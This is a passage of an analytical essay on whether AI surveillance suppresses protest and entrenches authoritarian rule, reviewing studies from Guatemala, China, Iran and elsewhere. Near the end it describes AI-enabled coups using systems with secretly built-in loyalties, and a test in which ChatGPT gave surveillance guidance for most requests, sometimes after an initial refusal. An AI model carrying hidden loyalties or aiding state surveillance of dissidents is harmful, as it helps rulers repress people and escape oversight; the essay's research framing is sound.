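In one version of the analysis, more documentation a month earlier is associated with less repression of organizing, while more documentation six months earlier is associated with much more. Several coefficients change sign in other versions. Sullivan acknowledges that the precise effect of the reports is unclear. The analysis also relies on a single instrument for two kinds of repression. The direction of the results is more credible than their size, because comparisons that don't use the instrument also show less dissent after action against organizing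 and more after action against open challenges.

The results also differ by place. In municipalities where more than half the population could read, which Sullivan treats as a sign of a stronger state, repressing organizing reduced later challenges, while repressing open challenges had no significant effect. In less literate municipalities, the only significant effect was a backlash against repressing open challenges. If these results are right, a government with a strong presence everywhere has less to fear from backlash than Guatemala's did. But many less literate municipalities were in the indigenous highlands, so the split also separates regions with different histories. The two groups also total about 41,000 observations, more than the 34,775 in the full sample, which is another reason for caution.

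Early repression may provoke less anger because fewer people see it. It also removes the meetings and money that an angry population would need to act. *Undermining Resistance*, a companion article by Sullivan (2016), found that the Guatemalan police aimed this kind of repression at groups with radical demands.

Guatemala's wider campaign was far less precise. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Doctoral Student Researches Violence in Guatemala*, roughly 180,000 citizens were killed, although estimates of the number of armed guerrillas never exceeded 3,000. Sullivan used a list of massacres from the country's truth commission to test their effect. Open challenges increased after massacres in municipalities where police had recorded organizing in the previous six months. Where police had recorded none, the increase was smaller and not statistically significant. This supports Kalyvas's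 idea that indiscriminate violence backfires when people have an organization to join, although the difference between the two estimates is small enough to be due to chance.

The timing explanation fits Moscow, Xinjiang and other Chinese cities fairly well. It fits Iran badly. Thousands of early arrests there in 2025 did not prevent an uprising, probably because the uprising needed few organizers. It also does not fit the White Paper protests, where Chinese police acted after people had mobilized and no visible backlash followed. This may be because most participants received a phone call or a visit rather than a beating, and because the government soon dropped the policy they were protesting against.

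### Who enforced

Once a very large crowd has formed, the outcome depends mostly on whether security forces will act against it. Leipzig's leaders held back their forces in October 1989, and Hungary's police fined nobody after Budapest Pride, but Iranian forces fired on protesters. All three governments could have identified many of the participants.

However, a government's willingness to enforce depends partly on how strong the opposition already is. Leipzig's leaders held back because 70,000 people came, and would probably have broken up a march of 2,000. Enforcement was not enough to suppress opposition in Vietnam, where American forces had plenty of bombs and were willing to use them, or in Georgia, where people kept protesting despite heavy police fines.

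The kind of enforcer matters too, since China's grid workers can settle complaints as well as threaten people.

### Digital repression across dictatorships

Case comparisons can't show how common any of these patterns is. In *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020) studied dictatorships around the world between 2001 and 2017. Their index combines six expert ratings: censorship, monitoring and shutdowns of social media, filtering and shutdowns of the internet, and the creation of state-controlled alternatives to social media. They asked whether a dictatorship had less protest in the year after its score rose, allowing for its technical capacity, population, the leader's time in office and the general rise in protest.

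The study found that digital repression lowered the risk of protest. Governments that used more of it also used more torture and imprisonment, so it seems to have supplemented violence rather than replaced it. The link between digital repression and how long regimes lasted was small and not statistically significant.

The finding about violence makes the finding about protest harder to interpret. If a government increases censorship and imprisonment at the same time, protest may fall because of the imprisonment. Cambodia, which Frantz and colleagues use as an illustration, has this problem. After a fraudulent election in July 2013, the government used force against protesters, temporarily blocked Facebook and closed internet cafés in one province. It set up a "Cyber War Team" in late 2014 and took wide powers over telecommunications companies in late 2015. Protests fell from 36 in 2014 to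 one by 2017, but the movement had begun to fade by July 2014, before the government had the team or the new powers.

The index also has no item for cameras or facial recognition, so it is evidence about internet control more than about AI surveillance. Its six parts rise and fall together so closely that researchers can't use it to tell which of them matters.

A larger literature covers a much wider subject. *The digital repression of social movements, protest, and activism*, a 2022 review by Earl, Maher and Pan, draws on work from many disciplines. According to Scientific American, it covers 192 studies and includes repression by local police forces, companies and powerful individuals as well as by dictatorships. Earl told the magazine that governments already used many repressive tools before digital media. That is a good reason to use the older evidence from Poland or Guatemala, though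 it doesn't show whether people resent a camera as much as an informer.

### Do people resent software more than informers?

Three sets of experiments seem to give different answers. Xu, who also studied the Golden Shield, tested the question on 539 students at two Chinese universities in March 2019 (*The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*). The participants read about a university that moved students into worse dormitories without a refund, and about students who were planning to petition the education ministry. Some then read that the university was using student informers, some that it was monitoring people online, and some that it didn't know who was taking part.

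The main results come from 353 students who answered the same questions before and after reading about the surveillance:

| Outcome | Informers | Digital surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in other students (0 to 10, average 6.1) | −1.4 | −0.6 |
| Approval of the university (0 to 10, average 5.2) | −1.4 | No significant change |
| Willingness to join the petition (1 to 4, average 2.3) | No significant change in the main analysis | −0.28 |
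| Expected share of students taking part (average 43.7%) | −17.9 points | −15.8 points |

Digital surveillance therefore deterred people at least as well as informers did and offended them less. Xu also found that it worked mainly by changing what students expected others to do, as the threshold model predicts, rather than by reducing their trust in one another.

However, students in this comparison may have objected to the betrayal more than to human surveillance as such. The description of informers reminded them of betrayal and of people trading secrets for personal gain, while the description of digital surveillance had no equivalent. Xu also cites Hager and Krakowski's Polish study as evidence that in-person surveillance can spark protest, but the 2024 correction removed most of the support for that result.

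Xu also found evidence outside the classroom, in a national survey that was under way in August 2015, when explosions in the port of Tianjin killed 173 people and the government sharply increased online surveillance and censorship. People interviewed afterwards had less confidence in free speech and in petitioning the government than people interviewed just before, but they trusted one another just as much. The disaster itself could have shaken people's confidence in the government, and Xu attributes a fall in the government's legitimacy to it. But Xu attributes the fall in confidence about speaking out to surveillance, partly because people felt less secure in provinces with more surveillance capacity.

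People may tolerate digital surveillance partly because they don't think about what it is for. For *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) surveyed 2,133 Chinese internet users in spring 2023. All respondents read that surveillance helped fight crime and the pandemic. Some also read that the state used it to collect data on citizens, to suppress dissent, or both. These additional texts gave real examples, such as the health codes that had stopped bank depositors from travelling.

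On a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support), average support was about 3.35 for cameras in public places, 2.7 for tracking phones' locations and 2.2 for analysing phone activity. Reading about both monitoring and repression lowered these scores by 0.12, 0.27 and 0.22, respectively. These effects are real but small, and most people still supported street cameras. The study also measured "resistance" only through answers to an anonymous questionnaire. But police officers told Chen and Zhan that they preferred location tracking because it was convenient and accurate, so the police rely heavily on a method that people support less than cameras.

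*Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) found that people in the United States resisted algorithms more than human monitors. In one of its four experiments, 157 students came up with ideas for a theme park over a video call while either a research assistant or a supposed AI monitored them. After three minutes, the monitor told them they were not producing enough ideas. Afterwards, 30.9% of the students monitored by the AI criticized the monitoring, compared with 6.6% of those monitored by the assistant. The AI group also produced fewer ideas, an average of 6.1 compared with 8.4. In a second experiment, which made the two conditions more alike, the gap in criticism was smaller, with 11.7% of those monitored by the AI criticizing the monitoring and none of those monitored by a human doing so.

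Schlund and Zitek think people expect software to ignore context and misread them, so they feel less free when it monitors them. When participants imagined a call centre that monitored them only to help them improve, the difference disappeared. Raveendhran and Fast (2021) had argued that tracking feels less unpleasant when people believe no human is watching.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Xu's human monitor was a fellow student who secretly sold information, while the American one was a research assistant doing her job openly, whom students may have thought it rude to criticize. More importantly, nobody in the American experiments risked punishment for complaining, while Xu reminded students that the university could interrogate them and put a demerit on their record. Such threats can deter people from acting even when surveillance makes them more resentful.

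Some evidence that repression can provoke opposition comes from repression much harsher than surveillance. *Political repression motivates anti-government violence* (Bartusevičius, van Leeuwen and Petersen, 2023) found, in survey data covering 65 countries, that people who felt more repressed were more willing to use violence for a political cause. In the largest dataset, the gap in willingness between people who felt completely free and those who felt not at all free was about 4 percentage points. Opponents of a government are also more likely to attract repression and to notice it, so causation could run the other way. But randomized experiments in Belarus, Venezuela and Nicaragua also found that thinking about repression increased the motivation to fight it.

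Whether people act on that motivation seems to depend on how dangerous it is to do so. Bartusevičius and colleagues cite research on the 1932–1934 famine in Soviet Ukraine. Districts that suffered more were more loyal to Moscow than others while disloyalty was dangerous, and less loyal when it was not. Quiet under surveillance may therefore be a poor guide to how people will behave if it weakens.

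*Exposing State Repression*, a study of Chinese protesters' online posts, found that 26.4% of protesters who mentioned repression also called on others to mobilize, compared with 8.6% of those who did not. But protesters willing to post about repression were probably bolder to begin with, which could explain some of the difference.

### The arithmetic of false positives

Resentment matters more if the police punish many innocent people, and Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that AI makes this unavoidable. Software that predicts who is dangerous needs a cut-off score. A low cut-off flags many innocent people (false positives), while a high one misses real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this trade-off the autocrat's calibration dilemma. It is worst when a very small share of the population belongs to the group the police are looking for, which is called a low *base rate*.

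Suppose 1,000 of a region's 10 million people are organizers, and the police have software that correctly classifies 99% of organizers and 99% of everyone else. It flags 990 organizers, but also 1% of everyone else, or 99,990 people. If the police punish everyone on the list, about 99% of the people they punish are not organizers.

When organizers are rare, a large share of prisoners can be innocent, but this hardly weakens the deterrent. An organizer has a 99% chance of punishment and anyone else has a 1% chance, so the selectivity of the system is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. Someone deciding whether to organize would still be much safer staying at home.

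Now suppose better software cuts the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.01% and still finds 99% of organizers:

| | False-positive rate of 1% | False-positive rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Organizers flagged | 990 | 990 |
| Other people flagged | 99,990 | About 1,000 |
| Share of those flagged who are innocent | 99% | About 50% |
| Selectivity (q1 − q0) | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they write that "No amount of processing power can change this arithmetic of rare events." The second system still makes mistakes, and the police still have to choose a cut-off, but punishing 1,000 innocent people is a much smaller political problem than punishing 100,000. If each of those people has 20 close relatives and friends, the first system gives up to two million people a personal reason to be angry, and the second about 20,000.

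False positives can weaken deterrence if they make the police look arbitrary. If most of the people who disappear seem harmless, their neighbours may conclude that staying quiet won't protect them.

A government can also reduce mistakes by having officers check each flag. If they cleared 99% of the innocent people and kept 90% of the organizers, the original list of 100,980 would shrink to about 1,000 innocent people and 891 organizers. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that human checks create a bottleneck. At two hours a case, checking the whole list would take 110 officers about a year of full-time work. A region of 10 million people could easily afford that, though real investigations might take 20 times as long. A bigger obstacle is that officers may be unwilling to clear people. In one week in Xinjiang, they rejected fewer than one flag in fifty.

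The police also do not have to punish everyone they flag in the same way, and mistakenly phoning someone causes less anger than mistakenly imprisoning them. They could phone 100,000 people and detain only the few hundred who looked most dangerous, much as they did after the White Paper protests.

It is much less clear that software can reach a false-positive rate of 0.01% when predicting what people will do than when matching faces with photographs. Police can check a face match, but they have no complete list of secret organizers against which to measure prediction errors. The known rules in Xinjiang, such as flagging unusual electricity use, suggest that real systems can be far less accurate than the one in the example.

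The calibration argument also fits the zero-Covid policy less well than Anastasopoulos and Lian suggest. They call its sudden end "threshold whiplash", in which a government tightens control and then abruptly loosens it. But the health code was meant to find people at risk of infection, not rare dissidents, and the protesters mostly objected to lockdowns.

### Evasion and distorted data

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue more convincingly that people learn to avoid detection. Surveillance software is trained on past behaviour, so organizers who discover what it detects can leave their phones at home, invent new slang or meet in person. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control.

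Suppose the organizers in the example become so careful that the software finds only 20% of them, while it still flags 1% of everybody else. Selectivity then drops from 0.98 to 0.19. Evasion weakens the deterrent far more than false positives do, because it lowers the risk for the people the government wants to frighten. The Phoenix Program in Vietnam had the same problem with its confirmed suspects.

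Hiding from surveillance has drawbacks for the opposition too. An organizer without a phone reaches fewer people, as militants in Waziristan and Chinese protesters both found. The police may also treat evasion as a sign of guilt, as they do in Xinjiang when a phone drops off the network. This works best where few innocent people have a reason to hide, and it stops working if everyone starts leaving their phones at home.

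Bad data also weakens AI surveillance. Local officials may hide unrest to look competent or exaggerate threats to look vigilant, and companies selling the software have a reason to overstate how well it works. In Xinjiang, officers had more to fear from clearing a suspect than from detaining an innocent person, so software trained on detention records would also flag innocent people.

Technology can reduce some of this distortion, for example when Chinese cities track their grid workers. But even accurate reports are of little use if leaders ignore them, as East Germany's leaders did in 1989.

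Anastasopoulos and Lian also argue that AI surveillance gets much of its power from people's mistaken belief that the state sees everything. People censor themselves because of this belief, but once they watch the surveillance fail, their fear can turn to anger. The two cite research showing that people stop relying on an algorithm after they have seen it make mistakes. But people facing arrest can't ignore a surveillance system the way they could ignore a forecast. Errors can even make a system more frightening, as they did for Uyghurs who couldn't work out which apps or files would get them into trouble.

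Xu's experiment suggests that such a bluff can be effective while it lasts. Just reading about digital surveillance cut students' estimates of how many others would take part by more than a third. Budapest Pride suggests that the bluff fails when a crowd is too big to fine. In Moscow, police have kept their threat believable with a few hundred detentions.

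## Whether AI surveillance could make authoritarian rule last

A government can suppress protest for decades and still collapse when its ruler dies or its generals change sides. Suppressing protest is therefore not enough for *entrenchment*, in which a regime becomes much harder to remove, possibly for generations.

### The argument for entrenchment

The economist Bryan Caplan took up this question before modern AI existed, in his chapter "The Totalitarian Threat". In extracts published on Econlib (2005), he points out that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Hitler's ended in military defeat after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and after Mao's death the Chinese could return to relatively normal lives. Caplan asks whether totalitarian rule is bound to be short or whether these endings were accidents a future ruler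 could learn to avoid.

Caplan thinks that whether totalitarian rule lasts depends mostly on succession, because a regime stays totalitarian only if each new leader wants it to. A state that competes with freer countries has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind, but what those leaders learn can destroy their faith in the system. He concludes that the great dangers are any technology that helps solve the succession problem and any movement towards world government, because a world government would leave no freer countries to learn from.

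AI might be such a technology. The argument that it could entrench authoritarian rule rests on three premises:

1. AI can monitor everyone cheaply, including what they say and write.
2. AI can replace the soldiers, police and officials whose refusal to obey has ended regimes.
3. AI can keep pursuing a ruler's aims after the ruler is dead.

The simplest argument that AI surveillance could make authoritarian rule last is that it reduces the labor needed to monitor people. If 10 million people each send 50 messages a day and an analyst can skim 5,000 a day, reading everything would take 100,000 analysts. A secret police force without software therefore has to choose whose messages to read. With a language model, it could sort all of them.

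Romania in 1989 shows why replacing people with machines might matter. As Svolik recounts in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu ordered his security forces to disperse a hostile crowd, but when protests spread across the country the army refused to keep using force. He was under arrest within three days. Armed drones could not refuse such an order. But in every case so far, including Leipzig and Tehran, people decided whether to shoot.

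Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that an institution built from AI systems could pursue the same aims for millions of years. A ruler's instructions can be stored digitally in many places, and software can compare the copies and correct errors. AI systems following those instructions would not age or lose their convictions. Such an institution would require AI that can do nearly all the work of running a state, and developers who can reliably give it the aims they intend. Even some proponents consider the idea poorly supported. The Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”* admits that the blog's own discussion of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy".

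The evidence on protest bears mainly on cheap monitoring. It suggests that AI helps governments trace people and stop known critics, but that monitoring often fails to prevent an uprising that needs few organizers. The evidence bears only indirectly on replacing soldiers and police, by showing how much depends on whether they obey. It does not cover succession, because no ruler has yet left AI software to run the state after them. How much cameras reduce protest therefore does not settle whether AI could entrench a regime or help it outlive its founder.

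The available probabilities are personal judgements. Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more (Econlib, 2008). The career-advice organization 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1% in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, using a calculation it calls highly simplified. It seems considerably more likely that a single country's government would last fifty years longer than it otherwise would, but neither figure helps much in estimating that chance.

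### How dictators lose power

Svolik collected data on 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. This leaves out those who died naturally or left through an election, a vote by a ruling body or a hereditary succession. The cause was clear for 303 of them:

| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
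| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratize | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

On these figures, a surveillance system that stopped every crowd would have prevented only about a fifth of the removals. That probably understates the importance of crowds, because insiders often move against a leader when they see one. East Germany's Politburo removed Honecker eight days after 70,000 people marched in Leipzig. Uprisings may also be rare partly because dictators already work hard to prevent them.

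The figures are about leaders, however, and a coup is much more likely to remove a dictator than to end dictatorship. Leonid Brezhnev and his allies ousted Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, and the Soviet Union lasted another 27 years.

Svolik's theory suggests that surveillance could protect a dictator from insiders. A dictator shares power with allies such as generals and party officials, and no court can make him keep his promises to them. Their only effective check on him is the threat to replace him. If they are unsure that a rebellion would succeed, he can take more power in small steps without provoking one, until they can no longer stop him and he becomes what Svolik calls an established autocrat.

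Surveillance of the ruler's allies should speed this up, because plotters have to sound one another out before they act. It may also work better than surveillance of the public, since plotters make up a larger share of insiders than organizers do of the population. Suppose 10 of 500 senior insiders are plotting, and software classifies 99% of both plotters and loyal insiders correctly. It would flag about 10 plotters and 5 loyal insiders, a list short enough for a ruler to check. But senior insiders also know the most about how the state watches people, and some of them would be running the system.

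Established autocrats tend to rule for a long time, and when they lose power, their allies are usually not the cause. A foreign army overthrew Saddam Hussein, an uprising overthrew Muammar Gaddafi, and Stalin died of a stroke. If AI could suppress uprisings and preserve a dead ruler's aims, foreign intervention would be the main danger left. Svolik's work therefore fits the entrenchment argument better than the table alone suggests, as long as the people who operate the surveillance remain loyal.

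### Who controls the system

That condition is hard to meet, because an official who reads the generals' messages learns which of them are disloyal and can report them, blackmail them or join them.

Rulers who fear coups often divide their security services so that each can watch the others. But surveillance of the public works best when one agency holds all the data. If a ruler combines the databases to find dissidents, he also creates an agency that could overthrow him. Keeping them separate leaves gaps in what the state can detect.

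Punishing insiders is risky as well. Bove and Rivera argue in *Elite Co-optation, Repression, and Coups in Autocracies* that sharing power with the elite lowers the risk of a coup, while repressing it raises the risk. They expect elected legislatures to lower the risk by bringing the elite into government. If they are right, surveillance that leads to more purges could provoke the coups it was meant to prevent.

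Security agents can also weaken a ruler without plotting against him. *Preventive Repression* (2018), by Tiberiu Dragu and Adam Przeworski, models agents who can enrich themselves through "politics", using their influence to take some of what the ruler gains from power, or through "corruption", making money in ways that don't reduce his share. In the model, the ruler is better off and more likely to stay in power when politics is the agents' only option, even though it reduces his share.

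Corruption distorts the incentives of a ruler's agents to prevent threats. For example, an officer might spend the afternoon collecting bribes from shopkeepers instead of looking for conspirators. AI might help the ruler by reducing the number of officers he needs. But the few who remain could charge much larger bribes for favors such as deleting a name from a national watchlist.

*Strength in Numbers?* (Dragu and Gieczewski, 2024) uses another model to show that when corruption worsens, a state can spend more on security and still be less able to repress. Facial recognition contracts, which most studies of AI surveillance rely on, may be a misleading measure for the same reason.

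Replacing officers with software could also make it easier to seize power. Coups have always needed the cooperation of many people, and *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could remove that need. Leaders could deploy AI systems that are openly loyal to them alone. Somebody could build secret loyalties into systems that the state believes are its own. Or a small group could have exclusive access to far more capable AI than anyone else. The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* gives a roughly 10% chance of such a coup over the next 30 years.

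This threat complicates the entrenchment argument. A dictator who replaces his army with machines no longer has to fear mutiny by conscripts, but he has to trust whoever wrote, supplied or maintains the software. If one of them overthrew him, the new ruler would take over the same machines and face as little resistance. AI could therefore make individual dictators less secure while making dictatorship more durable. The 10% estimate covers seizures of power in both democracies and dictatorships, but doesn't measure how long the winners would keep it.

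### When technology helps both sides

Phones and messaging apps help people organize as well as helping the police watch them, so it isn't obvious that a government gains from better technology. Dragu and Lupu (2020), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, built a model of this problem. A government chooses how much effort, r, to put into preventive repression. An opposition group chooses how much effort, p, to put into organizing. S(r) is the chance that the government stops the group before it can organize, and G(p) is the chance that the group brings the government down if nobody stops it. Then:

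**chance that the government falls = [1 − S(r)] × G(p)**

Effort is a burden for both sides, and better technology reduces it for both. Each side increases its effort until the added burden of a little more would equal the added benefit. The government responds to an expected rise in organizing by repressing more, but the opposition organizes less if it expects more repression.

Better technology therefore always increases preventive repression in the model. It makes both repression and organizing easier, and easier organizing gives the government more to prevent. The opposition's effort can rise or fall, because organizing becomes easier but more likely to fail.

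A simple version with invented numbers shows what can happen. Let S(r) = r and G(p) = p, and let the two efforts cost ar²/2 and bp²/2. Solving for the point where neither side wants to change its effort gives r = 1/(1 + ab) and p = a/(1 + ab). Suppose technology keeps halving both a and b:

| Value of a and b | Chance of stopping the group early | Opposition's effort (0 to 1) | Chance that the government falls |
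|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6% | 0.24 | 22% |
| 2 | 20% | 0.40 | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.40 | 8% |

The government first becomes less secure, then much more secure. Dragu and Lupu claim only that a government's chance of falling need not move steadily in one direction, not that history must follow this path. They add that activists often understand a new technology before officials do, which could give the opposition an early advantage that later disappears.

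Some technologies mostly help one side. Dragu and Lupu suggest that facial recognition is useful to governments but not to opposition groups, while a new messaging app may help the opposition without giving the police new capabilities. In the model, a government always wants to block technology that only makes organizing easier. Governments that can install cameras and block such apps are more likely to entrench themselves than those that have to accept both.

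The model leaves out anger at repression, which can make people more determined to organize, and divisions within the government, such as officers who disobey or ministers who plot. Both matter a great deal in the cases. The model gives good reason to expect more preventive repression and fewer movements like Solidarity, but little basis for predicting whether a regime would survive a coup or a succession.

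### Loyalty after Stalin's famine

Fear can last a long time if the threat behind it lasts too. Stalin's agricultural policy and collective punishment of Ukraine starved more than three million people to death between 1932 and 1934. *Mass Repression and Political Loyalty* (Rozenas and Zhukov 2019), which Bartusevičius and colleagues cite, followed political behaviour in Ukrainian communities over eight decades. According to its abstract, the communities that suffered were more loyal because Moscow could credibly threaten retribution.

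Soviet officials may have treated rebellious districts more harshly, so a simple comparison could confuse the effects of the famine with its causes. According to Russia Matters' *Mass Repression and Political Loyalty*, a summary of an earlier version, the study used weather shocks as an instrumental variable. Bad weather damaged harvests and so worsened the famine in some places for reasons unrelated to politics. The method requires that this weather had no other lasting effect on how people there behaved. That seems reasonable, although places prone to crop failure might differ in other ways.

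If a government never lifted the threat, the findings suggest that people would go on behaving loyally, but it is harder to say what they would think. Ukrainians may have stayed hostile all along and hidden it, which would be preference falsification on a huge scale. A permanent surveillance state would then look stable but remain vulnerable to any interruption. Or much of the hostility may have formed later, once people could speak openly about a famine that the Soviet government had denied for decades. In that case, a state that kept listening to private conversations might stop parents from passing the memory on, and the grandchildren's generation might have little hostility to hide. The study measures behaviour, so it can't show which of these happened.

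If hidden hostility persists, a regime's survival depends on how often its threat of repression lapses, for example during a disputed succession or after losing a war. With a 2% chance of a lapse each year, a regime has a 64% chance of at least one in 50 years. Reducing the annual chance to 0.2% lowers this to about 10%. AI could plausibly reduce the annual chance that much by replacing people who might stop obeying. Over a thousand years, though, even an annual chance of 0.2% makes a lapse 86% likely. A crisis doesn't always cause a lapse. Iran's government kept control of the streets after the bombing killed Ali Khamenei in February 2026.

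### Do autocracies gain an advantage?

Some researchers doubt that AI has made dictatorships much stronger. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, treat China as the strongest test because its government is the most likely to have mastered control by algorithm. Yet recorded protests there continued to rise as surveillance grew. They argue that surveillance makes organizing harder but does nothing about unpaid wages or demolished homes. Censoring a post can even draw attention to it, and people who know the state is watching them may trust it less.

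These are good reasons to doubt that surveillance gives a government total control, but weaker evidence against entrenchment. A regime can survive thousands of local disputes over wages and housing every year. Carrozza and colleagues also accept that surveillance may be preventing other protests. The argument about trust is plausible but unproven. In Xu's experiment, Chinese students who read about digital surveillance approved of their university as much as before.

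An older argument holds that repression harms the ruler by hiding discontent from him, a problem the economist Ronald Wintrobe called the dictator's dilemma. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) models a regime so repressive that nobody can tell how popular the dictator is. He has to decide whether to mobilize his security forces without knowing whether there is a threat. But the opposition is equally uncertain about his popularity, which may help him. AI would ease the dilemma only if people kept expressing their real opinions in private messages.

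Carrozza and colleagues counter their own scepticism with the argument that AI may help governments that are becoming authoritarian more than those that have long been so. China built its surveillance over decades, on top of neighbourhood committees and local police who already knew the residents. Building surveillance without such a network used to be a very large task, but a government can now buy much of the equipment as a finished package.

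### Exports and language models

The trade in surveillance AI fits that prediction. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) found that China exports substantially more of this technology than other countries do. Autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import it and to buy it from China, especially after domestic unrest. In an earlier version of the paper, Beraja and colleagues found no such pattern in US exports of AI or in China's exports of other frontier technologies, so Chinese firms' general success in poorer markets is unlikely to explain the pattern. *Exporting the surveillance state via trade in AI*, a Brookings Institution summary, adds that countries with little AI investment of their own were particularly likely to import Chinese facial recognition.

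Political institutions also tended to deteriorate in countries that imported the technology, but this doesn't show that the imports caused the decline. A government frightened by protests might buy cameras in the same year that it arrests judges and closes newspapers, and it would probably have made the arrests and closures without the cameras. The trade data also can't show whether importing countries use the equipment well.

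Language models could supply some of the expertise such governments lack. Between March and May 2026, Hussain tested the public version of ChatGPT with 55 plainly worded requests for help with surveillance, such as planning camera networks, profiling individuals and writing code for facial recognition. It gave substantive guidance for 33 of them (60%). Some responses that began with a refusal still included detailed instructions or working code. Hussain chose the requests to explore what the system could produce, so the 60% figure does not estimate how often it would help a real official. Some of the requests could also have come from a company installing ordinary security cameras.

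A government with competent engineers gains little from such advice but may gain much more by using language models as analysts. Hussain cites earlier work showing that a few examples were enough to turn GPT-3, a model from 2020, into an accurate text classifier. Hussain also cites a warning that a state could use this capability to identify political dissent. Russia's Oculus project already uses automated text detection to find people who share banned material. The US military's Maven system reportedly includes a language model that searches and summarizes intelligence reports. Nobody has yet measured whether such tools reduce opposition.

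Democracies buy similar systems. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six, including Lavender in Gaza, the IJOP in Xinjiang, Moscow's Sfera, police facial-recognition vans in Britain and licence-plate readers in the United States. Democracies and autocracies shared many of the features that enable authoritarian practices, including the use of administrative data for policing and human checks that users ignored, although the researchers had expected these features to differ greatly between political systems. Systems split among many agencies and companies were not necessarily safer, because nobody was clearly responsible for them. Six systems, chosen partly because enough public information was available in English, can't show how common these problems are, and the comparison does not treat the systems as equally harmful.

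An elected leader who wanted to stay in power might find much of the surveillance equipment needed to do so already in place. As Carrozza and colleagues note, a facial recognition network connected to a national identity database is hard to dismantle, whoever is in office.
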